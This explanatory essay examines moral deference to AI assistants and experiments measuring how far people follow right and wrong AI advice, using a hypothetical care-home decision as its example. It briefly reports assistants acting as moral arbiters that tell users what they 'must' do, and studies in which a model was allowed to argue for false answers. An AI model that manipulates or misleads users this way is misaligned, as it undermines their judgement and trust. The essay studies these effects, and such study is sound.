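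Uneven competence matters more because assistants don't reliably indicate when they lack knowledge. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that conversational agents tend to produce believable content even when it is nonsensical or untrue, and that human-like behaviour may lead people to trust them despite their low reliability. The researchers are particularly concerned about high-risk tasks outside the user's expertise, such as managing money, because the user may be unable to challenge the assistant's recommendations.

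Ana would notice if the assistant got the neighbour's visits wrong. A false statement about how older people recover from falls might sound just as confident, and she would have nothing to compare it with. She needs to know how reliable the assistant is on that kind of question, and its tone can't tell her. (How accurate an assistant must be before following it pays is a separate calculation.)

### Google Morals

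Howell imagines a Google app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. He is happy to depend on Google Maps to find a restaurant, but he thinks something is wrong with learning from an app whether eating meat is permissible, even if moral questions have objective answers and the app reliably gives them. If he is right, making assistants more accurate would not fully solve the problem with moral deference.

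He distinguishes three kinds of moral deference, in increasing order of how much they trouble him:

- **Empirical:** the person defers about facts that bear on a moral question, such as how much an animal can suffer.
- **Derivative:** she asks what follows from values she already holds, as when someone asks a priest how to balance honesty against honouring her parents.
- **Foundational:** she takes on a value she didn't have before because the source endorses it.

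Derivative deference becomes more troubling when she doesn't know which of her values the adviser used, or how.

Interviewed by Pierson and Gibert in *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath describes a man who thinks eating meat is fine but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is wrong. His deference seems odd, but it wouldn't if he had turned left because she has a better sense of direction. But McGrath assumes that moral questions have correct answers, and thinks that deferring about them is in principle no worse than deferring about physics.

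She thinks the difficulty is identifying the experts. Lackey quotes her point that people normally recognise experts through some independent check that isn't in dispute, and that morality has no such check. If the assistant predicts that the care home will cost less than carers, Ana can check the prediction against the bills, but she has no similar way to check whether she owed her father another year at home.

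*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) gives two reasons not to rely on this argument alone. Ana only needs an adviser with the experience and judgement to be right about this question, not about every moral question. If widespread moral disagreement is a reason to distrust every adviser, it is also a reason for her to distrust herself.

### Knowing what is right without seeing why

Hills herself argues that someone can know that an act is right without understanding why. She treats understanding as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow an explanation of why the act is right and give one in her own words. She can also work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Hills compares this to know-how. Nobody learns to swim just by being told how, and moral understanding also takes practice.

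Suppose the care home is right for Ana's father, but she believes this only because the assistant told her. A year later her aunt also has several falls, but the aunt lives with her son and hates company. Because Ana doesn't understand why the care home was right for her father, she can't work out which of the reasons apply to her aunt and has to ask the assistant again.

Hills also thinks understanding matters to the moral worth of an action. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third person, who gives the right change only because somebody told her it was right. She may mean well, but on Hills's view her action has no moral worth because she didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right. Howell disagrees, arguing that someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong can later tell the truth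 because lying is wrong, without thinking about the priest.

Hills is writing about "pure" moral testimony, which comes without reasons. Assistants rarely give a recommendation without reasons, and the one Ana received came with several paragraphs of explanation. She could follow the explanation and repeat it to her brother in her own words that evening, which would give her two of the abilities on Hills's list. That makes it easy to mistake a good memory for understanding. Her aunt's case is a better test of whether she understands, because the explanation doesn't cover it.

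Howell doubts that understanding is quite what is missing when someone defers on a moral question. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and can then explain and defend everything that follows from the answer. Ursula has no theory and leaves the reasons to people who are better at giving them, but she reliably does and feels the right thing. Ursula seems the better person even though Urkel understands more.

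Howell therefore thinks the problem is one of character. A kind person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, but a belief held on someone else's word may not come with matching feelings and motives. Ana might accept that her father's attachment to his house matters a great deal, yet feel nothing as she clears out his kitchen. Hills replies that the feelings can come later, and that accepting a true moral belief on trust could be the first step. That seems plausible for Ana, who will visit her father for years and learn what the move meant to him.

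### The case for deferring

David Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, agrees that moral deference seems fishy but argues that it is sometimes a duty, because people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If a better judge is available and Ana insists on her own view, she takes a greater risk with her father's life so that she can do the thinking herself. This is a strong argument, because he would suffer most of the harm from her mistake.

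Enoch explains the fishiness by the emotions connected with moral judgement. A good daughter cares about her father's loneliness itself, not merely about doing whatever turns out to be right. If she defers, she may do the right thing without that concern. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) is also unconvinced by the usual objections to moral deference, including those based on understanding, virtue and autonomy, but defends a moderate pessimism on other grounds.

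Some people have particular reason to distrust their own judgement. Hills describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and sometimes can't see the reasons even when women explain them. Jones thinks he should take their word that something is sexist. McGrath mentions Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger, because their own stake distorts their view. Ana has a stake too, because she is exhausted and the care home would give her back her weekends. An assistant doesn't share that interest, but it has heard only her side, so its answer may repeat her bias in calmer language.

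The two camps are closer than they seem. Hills accepts that people with badly flawed judgement may do better to defer, and Howell thinks that deferring is often right even when it reveals a defect in the person. Enoch's argument implies that Ana has a duty to defer only if she can identify a better judge, and she has no good reason to think that the assistant is a better judge of what she owes her father.

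### Cost, medical risk and what Ana owes her father

Once Ana has chosen which costs to include, she can defer almost completely to the assistant on the total. It adds more reliably than she does, and she can check the result with a calculator. Her own rough estimate is still useful for catching large errors, such as a total ten times the figure in the home's brochure.

The assistant probably has far better information than Ana about how often people of 82 fall again after three falls, and she has no independent estimate worth averaging with its figure. But its only information about her father is what she has typed. She should therefore replace her guess with its general figure but still take into account what she knows about him, including the tablet. She can ask where the figure comes from, look it up, and ask a doctor who has examined him whether it applies, since the doctor is the better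 authority on that question.

Even an accurate estimate of a risk doesn't settle whether the risk is too high. If a man had a 30% chance of another serious fall in the next year, one family might find that unbearable, while another might accept it so that he could spend his last years in his own home.

Whether Ana should defer to the assistant about what she owes her father depends on the kind of help she asks for. Suppose she once promised never to put him in a care home, and believes that only serious danger could justify breaking such a promise. If she tells the assistant this and asks what follows, that is derivative deference, and she can check the answer against her principle. If she asks only which option is better, she doesn't know whose values produced the answer. She may end up deferring about the values themselves, which is the kind of deference Howell finds most troubling.

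The only part of the question on which she should defer to someone is how much her father would mind leaving, and she should defer to him. He is the best authority on his own attachment to the house, though he could be wrong about how he would feel after six months in the home. On Raz's test, she would do better to rely on his account than on her own impression or the assistant's. He doesn't have the same authority over what she owes him, because parents can ask for too much or too little.

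### Artificial moral advisers

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) propose software that would take a user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and tell her which option fits those principles best. They model it on the "ideal observer", an imagined judge who is fully informed and unbiased, but their system would start from the user's values. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) evaluates language models as moral assistants of this general sort.

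Such a system would offer derivative deference, so it would avoid the worst of Howell's worries. It might notice that Ana is applying a principle to her father that she would reject for herself. But it needs to know her principles, and she may not have settled them. People often find out how much a promise matters to them when they have to decide whether to break it. Ana has been frightened about falls since the spring, so a system that learned her values from her messages over those months might accurately tell her what she would choose when frightened.

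In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2020) instead propose a system that only asks questions. It would help users examine their own reasoning by asking about their concepts, facts and logic, and they would reach the conclusion themselves. Ana's assistant might ask whether she would still favour the care home if her father had never fallen, or what he would say about the list of considerations.

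Jäger's idea of a "Socratic authority" shows how this could work without moral expertise. Like Plato's Socrates, such an authority may not know the answer, but it can introduce new reasons and help people see how much weight their existing ones deserve. This largely avoids McGrath's problem of finding a moral expert, because Ana doesn't have to take the questioner's word for anything and can often see for herself when a question is bad.

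But an assistant also frames a decision by choosing which questions to ask. If it asked five questions about falls and one about the house, it would push Ana towards the care home without recommending it, and she might be less suspicious of her own answers than of a recommendation. Questions also do little for someone like Peter, who can't see the relevant reasons even after an explanation and would be better served by a reliable verdict.

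Users may not want to be questioned, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which an assistant acted as a moral arbiter on subjects such as spending, dating and careers. It told users what they "should" and "must" do without directing them back to their own values. They kept asking whether things were okay, and often accepted the verdicts with replies such as "you're right" and "I'll do it". A Socratic assistant would have to keep questioning people who came for permission, and many of them could get a verdict from another assistant in seconds.

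## Measure how far a user follows the assistant

Ana may defer to the assistant more than she means to, and she can't be sure how much. Its reasons may now feel like her own if she adopted them along with its answer. Researchers therefore observe what people do with advice instead of relying on what they report. They compare people's answers before and after the advice, or how people respond to right and wrong advice.

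Asking people how much they trust an assistant is easier than measuring how far they follow it, but less informative. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with help from AI. They point out that someone may trust a system a lot just because it agrees with them, or may have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

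### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose Ana guesses that carers at home would cost £100 a day. The assistant says £160, and she settles on £145. She has moved £45 of the £60 between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

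People usually give too little weight to advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when averaging the two views would be more accurate. A value of 0.75 is high compared with that typical shift.

But the weight doesn't show whether Ana was right to change her estimate. If carers really cost £110 a day, her first guess was better than her final estimate. An average weight can also mislead. If half of a group ignores the advice and the other half adopts it, the average is 0.5, though nobody compromised. The weight is also undefined when the advice matches the person's first guess, because the formula then divides by zero.

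### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Many decisions are choices between options, so researchers count how often people adopt the assistant's answer. This follow rate is hard to interpret alone, because a person who follows 80% of the advice might be rejecting exactly the 20% that is wrong, or rejecting answers at random. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant when it is right and keeping one's own view when it is wrong, so researchers need separate follow rates for right and wrong advice.

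In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. In words, they are:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
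- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A social worker might practise on old cases by judging whether each family qualified for funding. In 40 cases only the assistant is right, and she switches to its answer in 34 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 34 ÷ 40, or 0.85. In 20 cases only she is right, and she keeps her own answer in 5 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

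She therefore followed 85% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice in these cases. Her discrimination, the difference between the two follow rates, is 10 percentage points. She got 39 of the 60 answers right, and would have got 40 if she had always followed the assistant. She could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but rejecting advice lost her slightly more right answers than it gained.

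A change that improves one of these measures can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

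A combined score can hide whether people are better at telling right advice from wrong or are just following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no measurable difference between their effect on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, people can improve their overall score just by following more of it.

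Schemmer's measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If Ana already leans towards the care home and the assistant recommends it, neither measure would count her case, though she may stop thinking about her father's wish to stay once the assistant agrees with her.

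### Planting wrong answers

If an assistant is right 98% of the time, researchers who watch 1,000 consultations will see only about 20 mistakes. Those mistakes will probably involve hard questions, on which people might have done badly anyway. Many researchers therefore make some of the assistant's answers wrong on purpose. If they choose at random which answers to make wrong, the right and wrong advice will cover equally hard questions on average, and any difference in people's accuracy will come from the advice.

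*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments that used planted errors, including studies of nutrition decisions, medical information searches and maze solving. Some of the experiments paired the errors with explanations or expressions of uncertainty to see whether these changed how people responded.

One drawback of this method is that researchers have to deceive the participants and explain the deception afterwards. Another is that planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and they are usually far more common. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can measure how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they will get one outside the experiment.

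### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Shaw and Nave used planted errors to test for cognitive surrender. Their January 2026 paper covers three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, including a small extra online sample. Each person tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

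Participants with access to the assistant, a version of ChatGPT running GPT-4o, could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it had a right answer ready and 31.5% when it had a wrong one. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult the assistant, they followed 92.7% of its right advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice, so their discrimination was 12.9 points.

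People with the assistant were also more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, 11.7 points above those working alone, although about half of the assistant's prepared answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they said they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

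Study 2 gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Study 3 offered some people 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was correct.

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
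| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | about 7.5 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The people in a hurry followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. This may be chance, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference between the hurried and unhurried groups in how selectively they followed advice. The time limit made good advice more useful. On puzzles without the assistant, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But hurried people who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it had the right answer and 12.1% when it had a wrong one.

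Incentives and feedback had a much larger effect on discrimination between right and wrong advice. They raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all advice. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both.

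Shaw and Nave count a trial as surrender when a person adopts the assistant's wrong answer, and as offloading when the person overrides it with the right one. Across the studies, people consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer in some trials, of which 73.2% counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong.

This probably overstates how often the assistant replaced anyone's thinking. Its wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give to these puzzles, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. Some participants must have reached the wrong answer themselves before seeing the same one from the assistant. Shaw and Nave didn't record participants' answers before the advice, so they can't separate these people from those who had no view.

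Their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate, which they don't make themselves, of how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. Wrong answers from the assistant lowered accuracy in Study 1 by 14.3 points across all the puzzles concerned, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant had no effect when the chat stayed closed, its wrong advice changed the answer from right to wrong on about 27 of every 100 puzzles where people opened the chat. People followed the wrong advice on about 80 of every 100, so they would probably have got most of those puzzles wrong anyway. The harm is still large, but the follow rate alone makes it look about three times as large as it was.

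### When following pays

An assistant that is wrong more often than right could still raise people's average accuracy on these puzzles. Shaw and Nave don't calculate a break-even point, but one follows from their Study 1 figures. If the assistant is right in a share *r* of cases, people who have it will on average solve 71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) per cent of the puzzles. When *r* is about 36% (14.3 ÷ 39.5), this equals the 45.8% that people solved alone.

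The calculation assumes that people would treat such an assistant as they treated one that was right half the time. They might instead notice the mistakes and stop asking it. The figure is also low partly because the puzzles are designed to fool people, and people who do badly alone lose less from bad advice.

In Study 3, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 31% for people without incentives and feedback, but about 53% for people with them, because the second group did much better alone. The second group solved 64.2% of puzzles without the assistant and 63.3% with it, so an assistant that was right about half the time gave no average benefit to people who had a reason to think carefully.

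If an assistant were right 90% of the time and people used it as they did in Study 1, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, 21 points more than they would alone. An employer who looked only at that figure might conclude that the staff's judgement had improved, although they would still be following four out of five of the wrong answers they consulted. If the staff copied every answer without thinking, they would score 90%, so average accuracy can rise even as people stop checking the answers.

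By Raz's track-record argument, it might be sensible for a user to copy every answer, for instance if the assistant is right 95% of the time and she can't tell which answers are wrong. Her discrimination would be zero, but that wouldn't show that she was foolish to trust the assistant.

Discrimination is also zero for someone who rejects all advice, so it needs reporting alongside both follow rates. Judging whether the trust was warranted also requires knowing how often the assistant is right on that kind of question and how often the user is right alone. The participants in Study 1 didn't know that half the answers would be wrong, so anyone who had found ChatGPT reliable on simple arithmetic had some reason to believe its answer about the price of a ball.

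### Whether people notice a bad record

Warranted trust should fall when an assistant keeps getting things wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their experiments are a useful independent check on Shaw and Nave's design, though they don't repeat it, partly because the researchers recorded people's answers before showing them the advice.

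Students answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about.

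In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those with a consistently right assistant adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those with a consistently wrong one. In the second experiment, students received no feedback and the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to whether they followed the assistant.

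An unsure person might have changed their answer anyway, so Jones and colleagues compared these rates with a chance baseline. If a person's confidence is *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, their baseline chance of switching is (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, which ranges from 0% for someone who is certain to 50% for someone with no confidence. The baseline in the first experiment averaged 40%, so even the consistently wrong assistant was persuasive.

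The third experiment, with 420 participants, was a harder test for the assistant because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among those who talked with the assistant and received feedback, 67% gave up the right answer when the assistant had been right before, and 21% did so when it had been wrong before. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer, with no argument. Across all conditions, hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations persuaded 42%.

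These results make the assumption behind the 36% break-even point more plausible for people who get no feedback, since they may keep using a bad assistant much as they would a good one. They also suggest that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's Study 3.

People could sometimes tell right advice from wrong without knowing the assistant's track record. The first conversation in the first two experiments was about a question they felt very sure about. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded 84% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a discrimination of 27 points. On the fifth question, which people were unsure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Discrimination seems to depend heavily on what people already know.

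The design probably exaggerates how persuasive an ordinary assistant is, because Jones and colleagues told the model to argue as effectively as it could and allowed it to make false claims. In the first experiment, they called the model "an advisor" in the instructions and didn't say it was an AI, so its arguments may have persuaded people more than any trust in AI did. In a fourth experiment, however, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

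### Giving up "I don't know"

The measures so far concern which answer a person gives. But people can also decline to answer because they don't know enough. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice changes whether people do this. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that a model trained mostly on text would probably get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

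In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had produced earlier. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

A guess cost nothing in those two experiments, so the next three paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined. The data didn't support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that the money would make people decline more often, with a smaller increase among those who had AI. In the third of these experiments, the advice appeared automatically beside each question. Even with money at stake, people who saw it declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for people who didn't.

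People playing for no money were more confident with AI but less accurate. In the one experiment that measured confidence, they rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across the three experiments that compared playing for money with playing for none, those playing for none got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some of them must have given up right answers, or answers they could have reached, for wrong ones, so the AI was doing more than filling gaps in what they knew.

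Participants may have been sensible to rely on the assistant even though its advice was usually wrong, because whether it is sensible to believe advice depends on what one knows at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. Someone whose assistant usually answers questions about films correctly has a reason to believe its answer to a question about a turtle.

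The effect of money is better evidence that some people were being careless. In the two experiments where advice was optional, people asked for it less often when they could lose money. In all three, people with access to AI gave more right answers when money was at stake, though the available advice was the same. At least some of them could apparently have done better without that incentive. They were still far less willing to decline than people without AI, though the penalty was very small, at 10 cents.

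The film study tested an extreme case in which the advice was almost always wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. These experiments don't show how much less often people say "I don't know" when an assistant is usually right, or whether that would harm them.

For Ana, "I don't know yet" would be a good answer to whether her father should move. It might lead her to arrange a trial stay or ask his doctor about the blood-pressure tablet. If a fluent recommendation made her stop considering that answer, none of the standard measures of reliance would record the loss. Studies could easily add "I don't know yet" as an option before and after the advice, and count how many people stop choosing it.

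### What the experiments can't carry over

How people handle a bat-and-ball puzzle is a poor guide to how Ana would handle a decision about her father. She has far more reason to be careful than a participant who might win 20 cents, and the incentive results suggest that people check more when they have something to lose. But high stakes can also make a verdict more attractive, especially to someone who is tired and afraid of being blamed, and we can learn little about that effect from experiments with small payments.

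People also get much less feedback outside the laboratory. Ana can check the assistant's sums, but when it comes to the recommendation, she is closer to the students who never found out the answers and kept believing an assistant that was always wrong.

Measuring reliance can change it, too. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers need that first answer to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. But someone who has just written down an answer has already thought about the question and may feel committed to the answer. In ordinary use, Ana can ask the assistant before she has formed a view. An experiment that makes her answer first may underestimate how much she usually relies on the assistant.

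The film experiments may show this sort of problem. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence after each question, those without AI or money at stake declined to answer 17% of the time. When the next experiment dropped the ratings, the figure was 32%. The researchers had suspected that asking for confidence encouraged people to guess. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the experiments used different people and differed in other ways, but it gives a good reason to vary the method. Shaw and Nave let people consult the assistant first, while Jones and colleagues did not, and both found that people followed a great deal of wrong advice.

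The choice of participants also matters. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, often recruited online. About half acknowledged this as a limitation. A social worker who has arranged 200 care-home placements might reject bad advice that a student would accept. She might also have stopped reading the advice closely after the first 50 placements.

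### Advice with no right answer

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and discrimination all require someone to know which answer is right, so nobody can calculate them for Ana's question about whether her father should move. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers have mostly developed these measures for tasks with a fixed answer, and generated text often doesn't have one.

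The factual parts of the decision are easier to test. Researchers could give volunteers an invented file like Ana's, with a summary that leaves out the tablet, and count how many notice the omission. An organisation could do the same with practice cases for its social workers, as long as it kept planted errors out of real cases. This would measure whether people check the summary, which they need to do even when the final choice depends on values.

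Researchers can also measure influence without deciding who is right. They could give everyone the same invented file, with a recommendation for the care home in a randomly chosen half of the copies and for carers at home in the rest. If nearly everyone chose what their copy recommended, the recommendation would be determining most people's choices. A smaller effect would be harder to interpret, because a careful reader might change her mind after weighing the good reasons given with each recommendation.

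The weight of advice can be used in the same way. Suppose that before reading anything, Ana rates the importance of her father's wish to stay at 70 out of 100. The assistant suggests 30, and she ends at 40. She has moved 30 of the 40 points, which is again a weight of 0.75. The assistant has changed her values as well as her information, though 40 may still be the right number. If she asks herself what persuaded her and can name a consideration she had missed, such as how lonely he has been since the spring, she may have good grounds for the change. But if she can say only that 70 now seems too high, the assistant has probably done that part of the weighing for her.

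Ana will make this decision only once, so she can't calculate a follow rate from it, but she can roughly estimate one from her months of smaller questions. She could look through the log for times when she checked an answer, rejected it or asked for the reasons. If she never disagreed with the assistant, it may have been right every time, but she would need to check a few of its answers to find out.

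## Test what the user can do without the assistant

A social worker who rejects most of an assistant's wrong advice today may reject less of it in two years, because she will have assessed fewer cases herself. If she does follow wrong advice more often, the increase alone doesn't show whether her own ability has declined or the assistant has become more persuasive. A removal test measures her ability directly by having her assess cases without the assistant after a period of working with it.

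### How a removal test works

Everyone first does the task unaided, which gives a baseline. One group then works with the assistant for a while, and a control group does the same work without it. Finally, both groups do the task unaided again.

Suppose an organisation employs 200 social workers who judge whether families qualify for funding. It tests them on old cases with known answers, then randomly assigns 100 of the workers to use an assistant for three months.

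| | Unaided, before | During the three months | Unaided, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60% | 85% with the assistant | 52% | −8 points |
| Controls | 60% | 61% without it | 61% | +1 point |

If the assistant had no effect on the users' ability, they would presumably have gained a point too. The loss attributable to assistance is therefore 9 points:

(52 − 60) − (61 − 60) = −9

A control group can reverse a study's conclusion. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles that involved using logical clues to put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some people could have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged, in exchange for either a smaller or a larger fraction of a point. Everyone was faster by the end. The control group gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, the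 larger-penalty group gained 1.66, and the smaller-penalty group gained 1.32. Without the control group, the smaller penalty would seem to have let people use the AI and still learn to solve puzzles. The comparison suggests that they learned less than they would have alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The groups were equally accurate in the final test, but the smaller-penalty group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the control group.

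People also change for reasons unconnected with AI, such as practice, tiredness and forgetting. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, therefore define the effect of using AI as the difference between the state it leaves someone in and the state they would have reached by another route. They reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. Some of them talked to an AI that corrected the misconception, and others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, the corrected group believed the misconception less strongly by about 37 points on a 100-point scale. Two months later, the gap was 21 points. The correction seems to have lost almost half its effect, but the corrected people had moved only 6 points back towards their old belief. The other 10 points came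 from the neutral group, whose belief weakened although nobody had corrected it. (This assumes that the people who dropped out were similar to those who stayed.)

### Randomised trials

The best-known removal test is a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students who practised with GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than a control group without it, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which they took without the assistant. Another group, which used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and not detectably lower on the exam.

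The exam result is less certain than people usually suggest, because the researchers assigned whole classes to the different conditions and the main analysis covers only 44 classes. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to so few classes, the estimated loss was still 5.4 points out of 100, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The large gains in practice were not in doubt. For the hint-giving tutor, the plausible effect on the exam ran from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 3.3, so a very large improvement in practice was followed by little or no measurable improvement on the exam. The students also took the exam only minutes after practising, so it can't show what they remembered a month later.

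*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

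Some of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, and those who had not solved 77%. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points.

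People who had used AI also skipped more of the test problems. They skipped 20% in the first trial, compared with 11% for controls, and 8% in the reading trial, compared with 1%. The difference in the second trial, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. In each trial, the increase in skipping was about half as large as the drop in correct answers. Up to half of the apparent loss of ability may therefore have been less willingness to try, especially since pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just seen an AI finish a problem in seconds find their own work slower and harder by comparison. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they are capable of.

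A loss of persistence could matter more to Ana than a loss of skill. Deciding what she owes her father takes no special training, but she has to be willing to keep thinking about an unpleasant question for more than a few minutes. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the trials took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 working software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they hadn't finished the task significantly faster. According to Fan, the developers were learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). So those with AI had failed to gain a new skill rather than lost an old one, as had happened in part to the puzzle solvers with easy access to help.

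Other randomised trials have had mixed results. Fan reports that André Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. But in a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, 968 people practised expressing empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

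What people ask the AI to do may explain the difference. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the controls. Shen and Tamkin's lowest-scoring developers had delegated the work to the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who had asked for explanations gained the most, and people who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In the puzzle experiment, once Wu and colleagues accounted for how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help, how often they asked didn't predict their improvement.

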